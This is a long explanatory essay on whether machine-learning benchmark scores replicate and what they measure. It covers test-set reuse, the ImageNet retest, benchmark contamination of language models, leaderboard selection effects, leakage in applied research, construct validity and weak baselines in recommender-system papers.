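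He also credits the three practices, rather than neural networks, with the rapid progress of AI since about 2012. He argues that another technique would have improved in much the same way if laboratories had invested as heavily in it. This is hard to test because, by Donoho's own account, the world's computing power grew perhaps 10,000-fold over roughly the same period, and companies spent billions on research. History alone cannot separate the effect of open code from that of money and hardware. Much less evidence is needed for the more modest claim that open code and data let researchers find out quickly whether a method scores what its inventors reported. Even these checks are not always possible yet. Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026), in *Croissant Tasks*, complain that researchers often withhold their code or leave out settings that others would need.

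Strictly speaking, frictionless reproducibility is also about reproduction. Someone who reruns the photograph classifier on the same 10,000 test photographs will get 95.3% again, even if that score was partly luck. The benchmark can replace replication only if scores on those photographs are a good guide to scores on photographs nobody has used yet.

### Why a reused test set ought to fail

Textbooks have warned for decades that scores on a reused test set may be unreliable. The standard advice is to lock the test set away and use it once, at the end. Machine-learning researchers put their test sets on the internet instead, as Hardt observes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, appears in more than 15,000 papers. The danger is adaptive overfitting, in which researchers keep adjusting their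 models in response to test scores until the models suit the quirks of one test set.

Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) illustrates the danger with Freedman's paradox. Suppose an analyst wants to explain blood pressure using data on how much people eat of several hundred foods. The analyst picks out the foods that seem related to blood pressure, then runs a significance test on just those foods, using data from the same people. Even if every food is irrelevant, the result may well look significant, because the test doesn't account for how the foods were chosen. Google's researchers point out that this is another case of the garden of forking paths.

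A benchmark can go wrong in the same way. If someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a test set of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, each set will score close to 50%. If they then keep the 500 or so sets that scored above 50% and take the majority answer to each question, the combined answers will score about 57% on this test set. They would score only about 50% on any other test set, because they reflect no knowledge.

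Theory gives a rough idea of how inaccurate scores on a reused test set can become. If researchers choose k models before seeing any scores, the largest error among the scores on n test items grows roughly like √(log k / n). If they choose each model based on earlier scores, it can grow like √(k / n). For 1,000 models and 10,000 items, leaving out constants, the first figure is about 3 percentage points and the second about 32. With tens of thousands of evaluations on the same items, the second figure exceeds 100 percentage points and no longer limits the error.

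Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that makes it harder to overfit the test set by submitting repeatedly. It shows a new score only if the score beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Someone who submits random answers learns almost nothing, because nearly every submission returns the same score. Blum and Hardt proved that the best score on such a leaderboard stays close to the true performance of the best submission.

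Most benchmarks have no such rule, but *Datasets* suggests that publishing habits have a similar effect. Researchers publish a model only if it clearly beats the state of the art, so small accidental differences between test scores seldom influence what other people build. On this account, the preference for positive results, which did so much damage in psychology, partly protects machine learning. This custom limits what the field learns from a test set, but the explanation seems incomplete because a laboratory that has downloaded the test set sees all its own scores, including unpublished ones, and can learn from them in private. The chapter offers this explanation as only one of many possible ones.

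### ImageNet, rebuilt

The direct way to find out whether researchers have overfitted a test set is to make a new one. Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, that meant collecting photographs from the same website, Flickr, and paying online workers to confirm what each one showed. The new test sets had about 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, and they tested many well-known models on them.

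Every model was less accurate on the new test sets, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, a loss equal to about five years of progress. But the models stayed in almost the same order. The newer ones also lost less than the older ones, as Freiesleben and Zezulka note, and this is the best evidence against adaptive overfitting. Researchers had been looking at scores on the old test sets for longer when they built the newer models, so if they had been fitting the quirks of those test sets, the newer models should have lost the most.

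Recht and his co-workers concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. How much harder depended on how many workers had to agree that a photograph showed the object in question. When the team kept only the photographs with the highest agreement, the drop in accuracy disappeared. Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that most of the drop came from a subtle error in matching the new photographs to the old. Only a few workers had judged each photograph, so some hard photographs passed as easy ones by chance. After the correction for this error, only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

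Hullman and colleagues were evidently referring to this retest when they wrote that original claims had failed on new samples. Whether the retest was a failed replication depends on which claim was being tested. The claim "This model correctly names 76% of photographs like these" did fail, and it failed so easily that *Datasets* does not count such figures as general scientific knowledge. But most papers in this field claim that one method is better than another, and that claim mostly held up.

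In the Open Science Collaboration's 100 replications, the average psychological effect, usually a difference between two groups, shrank by half. The corresponding quantity in machine learning is the difference between two models' scores. In the retest, both models' scores fell, but the differences between them stayed about the same or grew. On this evidence, machine learning did considerably better than psychology.

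However, the retest covered famous models from different years, whose scores often differed by several points. It could not have shown whether a gain of half a point was real, because the standard error of a single score is nearly half a point with 10,000 photographs and larger with 2,000. A closer counterpart to the psychologists' project would retest 100 ordinary papers, most of them with small gains, each against its original baseline.

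New photographs collected and labelled by the same method also share any faults in that method. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about a fifth of ImageNet's photographs could reasonably have more than one label. They also describe another study in which experts supplied all the reasonable labels and the gaps between models narrowed.

The same retest gives defenders of benchmarks an argument for sharing one test set. In most sciences, researchers describe how they gathered their data and others gather their own. *Datasets* points out that if machine-learning researchers worked this way, comparison would be hopeless, because even a painstaking copy of ImageNet changed the scores by as much as five years of progress had. A fixed test set removes that source of confusion, but psychologists might envy it less than they first expect, because everyone's conclusions then depend on the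 same photographs.

### A hundred competitions

The ImageNet result might have been a fluke, so Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked at more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. As in the Netflix Prize, contestants see their scores on one part of the hidden data throughout the contest, and a second part, used only once, decides the final ranking. If contestants had overfitted the first part, their scores should have dropped on the second. The resulting paper, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, reported little evidence of substantial overfitting.

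This covers far more tasks and people than the ImageNet retest, and it answers Jantzen's worry that leaderboards encourage something like p-hacking, at least for contests run this way. It offers little evidence about other threats. Both parts of the hidden data normally come from the same source, so a shortcut such as the weather in the tank photographs would work equally well on both. Several researchers also worked on both studies, although anyone can check their conclusions against the public data.

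Hardt sums up benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning". They broke the statisticians' rules and worked anyway. He attributes this mostly to luck, which he thinks may now be running out.

### Test questions in the training data

The old defence of shared benchmarks assumed that everyone trained on the same data and that the test set was not in it. Language models learn from enormous collections of web pages, and many benchmarks are on the web. When test items end up in a model's training data, researchers call the benchmark contaminated. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out.

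Mingqi Wu, Zhihao Zhang and colleagues found a clear case in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, the first 60% of each question in the popular benchmark MATH-500. The model reproduced the rest word for word more than half the time, but never did so for questions from a benchmark published after its release. It very likely saw the MATH-500 questions in training.

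The evidence for software benchmarks is strong too, though less direct. For *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Shanchao Liang, Spandan Garg and Roshanak Zilouchian Moghaddam gave models bug reports from SWE-bench Verified and asked which file contained each bug, without showing them the code. The best model named the right file 76% of the time, compared with at most 53% for projects outside the benchmark. Some of that gap may reflect familiarity with famous projects rather than memory of the specific bugs. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had found that leading models, including its own, could recite details of some tasks or their published solutions, and that many of the tasks models still failed had faulty tests.

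Evidence of contamination shows that a model was trained on test questions, but not how much this raised its score. If every model had seen the questions equally often, the ranking might still be correct. Hardt worries more about unequal preparation, which can distort a ranking even if no test questions leak. If one company trains its model on thousands of similar exercises and another does not, the first model can score higher even if it is weaker.

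Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) observe in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that benchmarks for similar skills often rank language models in contradictory ways. As a remedy, they gave 61 models the same extra training on each of 24 benchmarks before testing them, and the rankings then agreed much better. This suggests that unequal preparation caused a good part of the disagreement. But outsiders usually cannot retrain the leading commercial models in this way, which are the ones people most want to compare.

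Another remedy is to use questions that did not exist when the models were trained. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper from Kaggle's staff, calls leakage the most important pitfall in testing these models. It recommends competitions in which independent teams attempt a new task during the same limited period. Kaggle has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound, and the second exam guarded against leakage in the same way for OpenThinker. However, a new competition has to replace each old one, and scores from different competitions are not directly comparable.

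Benchmark makers can also keep adding questions that current models get wrong. However, *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems page about the work of Hardt's group, reports a proof that progress on such a benchmark can stall after a few rounds.

### Many private entries, one public score

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models, type whatever they like, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. Because visitors supply the questions, there is no fixed list that could leak.

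In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues charged that a few large companies had an unfair advantage on Chatbot Arena. The companies could enter several versions of a model privately, look at the ratings and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the arena's votes, while 83 models with openly available weights together received less than a third. Companies can train on this data, and the paper's experiments suggested that doing so greatly improves results on arena-style questions.

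The arena's operators rejected the charge of unfairness and said the paper contained factual errors. They said every company was welcome to submit more models for testing, and that a company that chose to submit fewer had not been treated unfairly.

The reply is somewhat persuasive. If the private versions were equally good, picking the one with the highest rating would add only the best-of-many luck described earlier, and that advantage would fade as the published model collected new votes. If voters really preferred one version, choosing it was ordinary product development. Several of the paper's contributors also worked at Cohere, a smaller company that competes in the arena.

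But an open invitation is worth more to a company that can afford 27 versions than to a university that can afford one. A reader who sees one rating cannot know that it is the best of 27, just as readers of the Beatles study could not know about the third song. Meta's case also lacked Donoho's second ingredient, because nobody outside the company could rerun the model behind the score. The version of Llama 4 that came second in the arena was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and the version that people could download ranked far lower when the arena tested it.

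### Where nobody guards the test set

Many researchers in medicine, political science and other fields now use machine learning without a common task. The same team gathers the data, splits it into training and test sets, builds the model and reports the score. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews that had found leakage in such work, covering 17 fields and 294 affected papers. Individual reviews found problems in all 17 papers examined in satellite imaging, 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry, 23 of 41 in genomics and 11 of 58 in software engineering.

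These findings show that leakage is neither rare nor confined to one discipline. They can't be used to estimate how common it is in science, because the reviewers went looking for errors and chose their papers in different ways.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish three broad kinds of leakage. In the simplest, researchers do not properly separate the training and test data, for instance because the same patient appears in both. In the second, the model uses information it should not have, such as a prescription for blood-pressure drugs when the task is to predict who has high blood pressure. In the third, the test cases differ from the ones the researchers want to draw conclusions about, as when a model meant to predict the future is tested on the past.

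The civil-war papers show how easily competent people can make this mistake. In one of them, the researchers filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Suppose a country's income is missing for a year in which war broke out. If a program fills the gap by copying from similar cases, and its data include which cases ended in war, it will tend to copy the income of other countries at war. The filled-in figure then contains information about the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

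In the one paper whose claim survived correction, the model's lead over logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, shrank from a sizeable 0.14 to 0.015, a difference that hardly matters. Both figures compare the probability that each model rates a randomly chosen outbreak of war as riskier than a randomly chosen case of peace, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

*Datasets* argues that a shared benchmark could have prevented most failures of this kind. This is more convincing for the first kind of leakage than for the other two, since contestants cannot mix up training and test data if they never receive the test answers. But if the organisers leave the blood-pressure drugs in the data, every contestant will use them, and the leaderboard will rank contestants by how well they do so. A shared benchmark replaces many teams' mistakes with one organiser's, which helps only if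 the organiser is careful or critics catch the mistakes.

### Predicting teenagers' lives

Sociologists tried the common task method in 2017 with the Fragile Families Challenge. It used a survey that had followed more than 4,200 American families, many of them poor and with unmarried parents, for 15 years. Contestants received the earlier answers, with 12,942 variables per family, and tried to predict six outcomes for when the child was 15, including the child's grades, the household's material hardship and whether a parent had lost a job. The organisers scored the predictions on outcomes that were not yet public, so contestants could not adapt to them.

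The scoring rule compared each model with someone who always guesses the average:

score = 1 − (model's total squared error / total squared error from guessing the training average)

A perfect model would score 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The best scores among the 160 teams that submitted models were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and only 0.03 for job loss. A score of 0.19 means that the typical error was just 10% smaller than if the model had predicted the average grade for every child. Simple models with a few variables often did about as well as complicated ones.

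This negative result deserves to be believed. Judging by the record of leakage elsewhere, some of the 160 teams would probably have reported impressive accuracy if each had analysed the survey separately and scored itself. Here none could, and the failure of so many different approaches is much more informative than the failure of one.

The ranking of models was dependable in the ImageNet results but not here. When researchers resampled the test families at random with replacement, the winning model for predicting grades changed in more than half of the samples. The models' scores were so close that their order was largely due to chance.

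The result also doesn't prove that lives are unpredictable, as Freiesleben and Zezulka explain. All 160 teams used the same sample, which was small for so many variables, and adolescence may be an especially unsettled age. In another study, a model predicted the hourly wages of people in their forties with a score of 0.53. To learn what the models had missed, researchers interviewed 40 of the children and their families, concentrating on children whose grades the models had predicted badly. Some survey answers were too coarse or contained mistakes, and some important events had happened after the survey interviews. One girl had done better than predicted because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey didn't cover.

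## Does a benchmark score measure the ability it is named after?

Rerunning the Fragile Families contest would give the same scores, but it would not reveal that the survey had missed the people who helped one girl do well at school. Benchmark scores can have the same weakness. Suppose a language model gets 90% on GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school mathematics word problems, every time it is tested. If its developer then announces that the model is good at reasoning, the repeated runs do nothing to support that claim.

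Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s because they wanted to measure things like personality, which nobody can observe directly. Nobody can directly observe "reasoning" in a language model either.

### From right answers to "reasoning"

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, rather than of the test. A score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and broader conclusions need more of them. For GSM8K, the steps might look like this:

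| Step | Conclusion | Main assumptions | Evidence that would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would get about 90% on more problems of this kind | It has not seen the questions, and they are a large, random sample | A much lower score on newly written problems |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other tests of mathematical reasoning | Scores hold up when the questions or the scoring rule change | A low score on another test, or on the same problems reworded |
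| Conceptualisation | It is good at mathematical reasoning | The problems cover the main parts of reasoning, and the scoring rewards it | Correct answers from memory, or failures caused by misreading |
| Decision | A school should use it as a tutor | The score reflects what the school values, and using the model is fair and has no harmful side effects | Pupils who learn no more with it than without it |

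A model's GSM8K score may not show how well it would do on new questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues, who use GSM8K as a worked example, cite a study in which models did significantly worse on such questions, probably because some of the original questions were in their training data.

A benchmark score can be a poor measure of the ability it is named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites experiments in which changing the names in an arithmetic problem, or paraphrasing a question, drastically changed how well models did. The AIME, the competition exam on which researchers tested small reasoning models, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good AIME score is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve problems with large numbers, which are harder for language models.

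At the third step, a test can leave out part of the ability or depend on something else as well. GSM8K does both as a test of reasoning in general. It contains no legal arguments or scientific evidence, and its makers say that its difficulty comes partly from reading comprehension. A model can also fail because of arithmetic mistakes, which is why GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of primary-school mathematics, but that anyone who extends the result to "logical reasoning" should explain the connection. That seems fair, and it shows why calling a benchmark "valid" or "invalid" is unhelpful without saying for which claim.

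The third step can also fail because of the scoring rule. ImageNet's contest allowed five guesses per photograph and marked a model correct if any guess matched the label. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a picture of a dog in a street, labelled "miniature schnauzer". A model that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks. A model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets nothing, although its guesses are much more sensible.

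The last step has legal consequences. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. An official who relies on a score for this decision needs every earlier step to be valid and the score to track the danger in question.

When a step fails, researchers can often still defend a narrower claim. When they rebuilt ImageNet's test set, for example, the model rankings replicated but the accuracy figures did not.

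### Psychology's second debate

Psychologists first blamed the replication crisis mostly on statistics and selective publication. They later debated whether their measurements meant anything and how far their findings applied. In *Measurement Schmeasurement*, Flake and Fried (2020) coined the term "questionable measurement practices" for decisions that raise doubts about whether a study measured what it was supposed to. They argue that large samples and advanced statistics cannot repair a conclusion about depression if the questionnaire does not measure depression.

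These practices also give researchers more room to search for a good result. A researcher who adds up the answers to a ten-item questionnaire can include or leave out each item, which allows 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different totals. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measurement Matters* describes a clinical trial that tested whether heating the whole body relieves depression. Patients answered four depression scales, and the treatment beat the placebo on only one. The researchers put the other three results in the supplementary materials and did not mention them in the paper.

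Flake and Fried cite a review of emotion research in which 69% of 356 uses of a measure referred neither to earlier research nor to any systematic way of developing it. They want researchers to answer six questions in print:

- What is the concept?
- Why did they choose this measure?
- How did they use it?
- How did they turn the answers into a score?
- Did they change the measure?
- Did they make it up for this study?

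Honest answers would have exposed the missing depression scales, but they would not fix a bad questionnaire. Flake and Fried describe openness as only a first step.

Yarkoni, in *The generalizability crisis*, attacks the next step in the argument, from the study to the general claim. Psychologists usually state their theories in words and test them with statistics, and he argues that the two often refer to different things. Suppose 1,000 people memorise ten cheerful words and ten sad ones, and recall the cheerful words 4 percentage points more often. With so many people, the difference may be highly significant. But some words are easier to remember than others for reasons unrelated to mood. If the recall rates of individual words have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error from the choice of words alone is:

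10 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 4.5 points

Recruiting another 1,000 people would not reduce this figure. The experiment provides a lot of evidence about those twenty words but very little about cheerful words in general.

Statisticians deal with this by treating the words as a "random effect", a sample from a larger population. Yarkoni complains that psychologists routinely do this for people but seldom for words, tasks or laboratories, although they want to generalise about those too. The omission can greatly increase false positives.

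The journal that published *The generalizability crisis* printed 38 commentaries on it. One denied that the crisis existed. Another argued that random effects would not solve the problem, and several discussed psychologists' poorly defined concepts and measures. The doubt about random effects is reasonable because, although a researcher can draw words at random from a dictionary, nobody has a list of all possible memory tests to draw from.

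The same arithmetic applies to machine learning. A team that compares two methods on three datasets of 10,000 photographs each may know the scores on those datasets very precisely, but it has a sample of only three for a claim about datasets in general.

### What the makers of 445 benchmarks reported

Bean and colleagues' review of language-model benchmarks is machine learning's closest equivalent to the surveys that Flake and Fried cite. It began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model picked out 522 that seemed to introduce a relevant benchmark. Twenty-nine reviewers read those and kept 445. They answered 21 questions about each paper, on how its authors defined what they wanted to measure, chose the tasks, scored the answers and justified their claims.

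| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject | 35.2% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some questions at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

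The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, as with "harmlessness", which people understand in many ways. Since some benchmarks had no definition at all, only about four in ten had one that was widely agreed. Of the papers, 61.2% defined what they measured as a combination of several abilities, which makes a single score harder to interpret.

The percentages are less exact than they look. Only one reviewer answered the questions for most papers, and when two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table also counted some quite weak evidence, such as authors suggesting that their design better reflected what users want. A benchmark may still be good even if its authors never explained why. The review therefore shows that papers often give readers no reason to believe a benchmark measures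 the ability it is named after, but it could not show how many benchmarks fail to measure that ability.

### Do tests with the same name agree?

One way to check whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named after is to compare its scores with those from other benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models in a similar order, which psychologists call convergent validity. The two rankings should also be more similar to each other than to the ranking from a test of something else, which psychologists call discriminant validity.

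Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with one another, but they agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks. The researchers also tried to predict which questions each model would get right, first assuming that a model has one ability for both benchmarks in a pair, then that it has a separate ability for each. Assuming separate abilities should give better predictions if the benchmarks measure different things. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it improved predictions by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. By this measure, two reasoning benchmarks differed from each other slightly more than a reasoning benchmark differed from a knowledge benchmark.

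The method can detect a difference where one exists. Some safety benchmarks test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and others test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. For pairs with one benchmark of each kind, the improvement was 0.062.

Benchmarks of social bias did worse. In one question on BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score companies report for new commercial models, so a company could improve its reported bias score by making its model better at reasoning.

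How researchers grade the answers also matters. Benchmarks that used another language model to grade free-form answers tended to rank models similarly, whatever the benchmarks were supposed to measure. In one analysis, having the same format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than being designed to measure the same concept.

Desai and colleagues found that existing scores cannot separate reasoning from knowledge in a language model, which undermines an announcement that a model has improved at "reasoning" in particular. These results do not prove that the two abilities are the same. Newer and larger models tend to do better on almost everything, which alone would make both sets of scores rise together, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this trend.

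### Two tests of economic benchmarks

Some recent economic benchmarks are meant to stand in for paid work, and buyers consult them when choosing a model. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested whether they measure anything that other benchmarks miss. Zhu used data from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026, covering 96 versions of language models with scores on the same twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and pass marks in advance.

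The structural test looks for groups of benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together. Zhu first removed the part of each score that a model's release date could predict. Zhu then analyzed the remainder with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that explain many correlated scores. Zhu kept a factor only if it explained more variation than a factor found in random numbers would. One general factor met this criterion. The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, so they failed the structural test.

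In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark and forecast its scores from the other eleven, summarised either as a single average or as three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. This improvement was small but larger than chance would easily explain. The three factors did better than the average with linear forecasting methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

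Zhu presents these as opposite results and explains them by the tests' different standards. With only 96 models, a second factor must be strong to be distinguishable from noise, while a much weaker pattern can measurably improve a forecast. Zhu therefore recommends running both tests and saying which one a benchmark passed.

The results conflict less than the paper's title suggests. Three factors also forecast the eight benchmarks unrelated to paid work better than one average did, and the improvement was slightly larger than for the four economic benchmarks. This is evidence that one average leaves out something about the leaderboard as a whole, but not that economic work requires a separate ability. Zhu recognises that researchers testing for such an ability would have to hide all four economic benchmarks at once or compare the scores with performance in real jobs.

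### Does a forecast need a theory?

A buyer may not care what a benchmark measures. If models with high scores go on to handle customers' complaints well, the score is useful even if nobody can define the ability behind it. The psychologist Arthur Jensen defended IQ tests this way. According to *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023), he considered a test valid if it improved predictions of how well people do in "a larger, more important sphere of activity".

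This is a good argument for anyone who has the forecasts, but most benchmark makers don't have them. Fewer than a third of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review compared results with a more realistic setting, and Zhu's forecasts use results on some benchmarks to predict results on others, never performance in a workplace.

A benchmark-based forecast also has to be more accurate than one based only on a model's release date and scale. In Zhu's data, those two facts alone explained 46% of the variation in the hidden economic scores. A benchmark that mainly shows that newer models are better is little help to a company choosing between two models released this month.

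An accurate forecast may stop working without warning. Suppose scores on a mathematics test have always predicted how well models do a company's accounts, and developers then train their models on thousands of similar exercises. Scores rise, but the accounts may not improve. Someone who knew why the scores used to predict good accounting could tell whether they still would after the extra training, just as someone who knew that the tank detector relied on the weather could tell when it would fail. Buyers who don't know this can only keep checking the forecast against results, which is feasible for routine accounting but not for rare disasters.

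Somebody also has to decide which outcomes are worth forecasting. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li compare two collections of language tasks. SuperGLUE averages eight tasks into a single score for "general-purpose language understanding". HELM uses tasks chosen for their importance to society, reports several measures for each and lists what it leaves out. Neither choice is purely technical, but HELM's users can more easily see whether they share its designers' priorities.

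### What IQ tests can and cannot teach

Jensen's argument is one of several that machine learning has borrowed from intelligence testing. In both fields, testers set many small tasks, add up the results and rank the people or models tested. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and the psychologist Charles Spearman called the general factor that summarises this pattern *g*. Language models show the same pattern. Zhu cites a study of 591 models in which the average correlation between twelve tests was 0.73.

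The history of IQ testing is useful mostly as a warning. A general factor describes how scores vary together, and psychologists have argued for a century about what, if anything, it corresponds to in the mind. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also describe how test results can be self-fulfilling. If a school gives more teaching to pupils who score well, those pupils will probably do better later, and the test will seem to have predicted their success. Benchmark results can be self-fulfilling too, because a type of model that scores well attracts the money and specialised hardware that make its next version better.

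But the general factor may have a much simpler cause in language models than in people. Kearns argues that it largely stands in for a model's size, meaning its number of adjustable values. Developers choose the size, and larger models perform better in a fairly regular way. Human populations have nothing comparable. Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. On newer leaderboards, where companies mostly keep the size secret, Zhu found that release date plays a similar role. Calling this factor "general intelligence" would give a psychological name to something that partly reflects how developers build models.

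IQ researchers can also test thousands of separate people, whereas a leaderboard may list the same model several times with different settings. Zhu's 96 entries came from 89 models, many of them presumably related, so the entries provide less independent evidence than 96 people would.

IQ researchers can also point to decades of studies linking scores to education, jobs and health. Those studies were of people, so their findings do not carry over to a language model that takes the same test. Freiesleben and Zezulka advise against simply giving models tests designed for humans, because nobody knows whether a model arrives at its answers in a comparable way. A child who can solve a word problem about sharing apples can almost certainly count apples, but test makers cannot assume this of a language model and have to check skills like counting separately.

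## Which claims go unchecked when benchmarks decide publication?

The imaginary paper about the photograph classifier claims that the network scores 95.3%, that it beats older methods, that the new layer is the reason, and that it will also work on other people's photographs. Leaving out the versions that failed also implies that nobody needs to know about them. Other researchers have very different reasons to check each of these claims.

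| Claim | What a check takes | Who gains from checking | Chance of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method scores 95.3% | Running the authors' code | Rivals who want to build on it | High if the code is public |
| It works on other photographs | New data or real use | Users | Moderate, but often only after release |
| It beats older methods | Tuning the older methods just as carefully | Hardly anyone | Low |
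| The new layer is the reason | Controlled experiments, often with many training runs | People who want to understand the method | Low |
| The failed versions don't matter | Records that only the authors have | People about to try the same thing | Close to zero |

The last column is a judgement based on incentives, not a count of actual checks.

### What a record is worth

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) use interviews, archives and publication data to trace how benchmark scores became so important to careers in AI research. In their account, a state-of-the-art score gradually replaced theoretical novelty as what a paper needed for acceptance at a major conference, although such a score alone was not enough. The safest choice for a researcher is then to make a small improvement to the current best method. Chollet, who had complained of "folklore and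 magic spells", told them, "we're not doing science here. We're doing engineering."

Reviewers take much longer to judge an explanation than to find the bold number in a table. Diaz-Rodriguez complains that reviewers often treat large models and elaborate training as signs of depth.

But a common benchmark, even a crude one, can also settle arguments that have gone on for years. DARPA's first speech-recognition contest, in 1987, had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University entered a program built on hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings which sounds and words tend to follow one another. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The programs were scored on the share of words they transcribed correctly, a measure everyone involved knew was crude. The statistical model won narrowly, which might have been luck. The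 next year five more teams took part, and the statistical model beat the rule-based program decisively.

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher, makes a similar case for ImageNet in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023). He recalls that there was a stigma around neural networks, and that it took striking results on a benchmark everybody understood to change people's minds. He thinks that without such a benchmark, the change might have come many years later or not at all.

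These contests showed which approach scored higher, but not why. According to Koch and Peterson, AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, had nearly the same design as a network that LeCun built in 1989. They differed mainly in size. The older network had about 10,000 adjustable numbers, while AlexNet had 60 million because its makers had found a way to train it on graphics cards.

### Simple rivals that nobody had tuned

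Any time authors spend tuning a rival method can only shrink the gain they report. Reviewers see the rival's score but not how much effort went into tuning it. Finding out whether poor tuning inflated the gain requires someone with no stake in the new method to tune the old ones properly.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, tried to reproduce published results on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They searched four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed a neural network for producing a list of suggestions. They asked for any missing code or data and waited 30 days for an answer. They could reproduce the results of only seven papers with reasonable effort.

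They then compared the seven methods with much simpler ones, using the same data and scoring. One simple method recommends items similar to those a person already liked, and another recommends the most popular items to everyone. For each adjustable method, they tried 35 combinations of settings. Simple methods often beat six of the seven neural networks.

On one dataset of product reviews, a network called CMN placed the item a user had chosen among its top five suggestions 42% of the time. Ranking items by popularity, with the same list for every user, did so 54% of the time. The paper that introduced CMN did not include this popularity ranking in its comparison.

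SpectralCF, another of the networks, found 50% more of the relevant films than the best simple method on the training and test sets that its inventors had published for a collection of film ratings. But the popularity of the films in the test set was very different from what a random split would produce. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split the ratings at random, as the paper said the inventors had done, SpectralCF did slightly worse than the list of most popular films. They asked the inventors about the test set and received no explanation.

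The exception, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10–20%. Its lead over an older linear method was at most about 5%, and it had no lead on one common measure.

A weak baseline can spread from paper to paper. Several later papers used a network called NeuMF as their state-of-the-art baseline, but two simple methods beat NeuMF on one of the two datasets it was originally tested on, and a linear method from 2011 beat it on the other. A new network that outperforms NeuMF may therefore still be worse than the 2011 method. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues call this "phantom progress".

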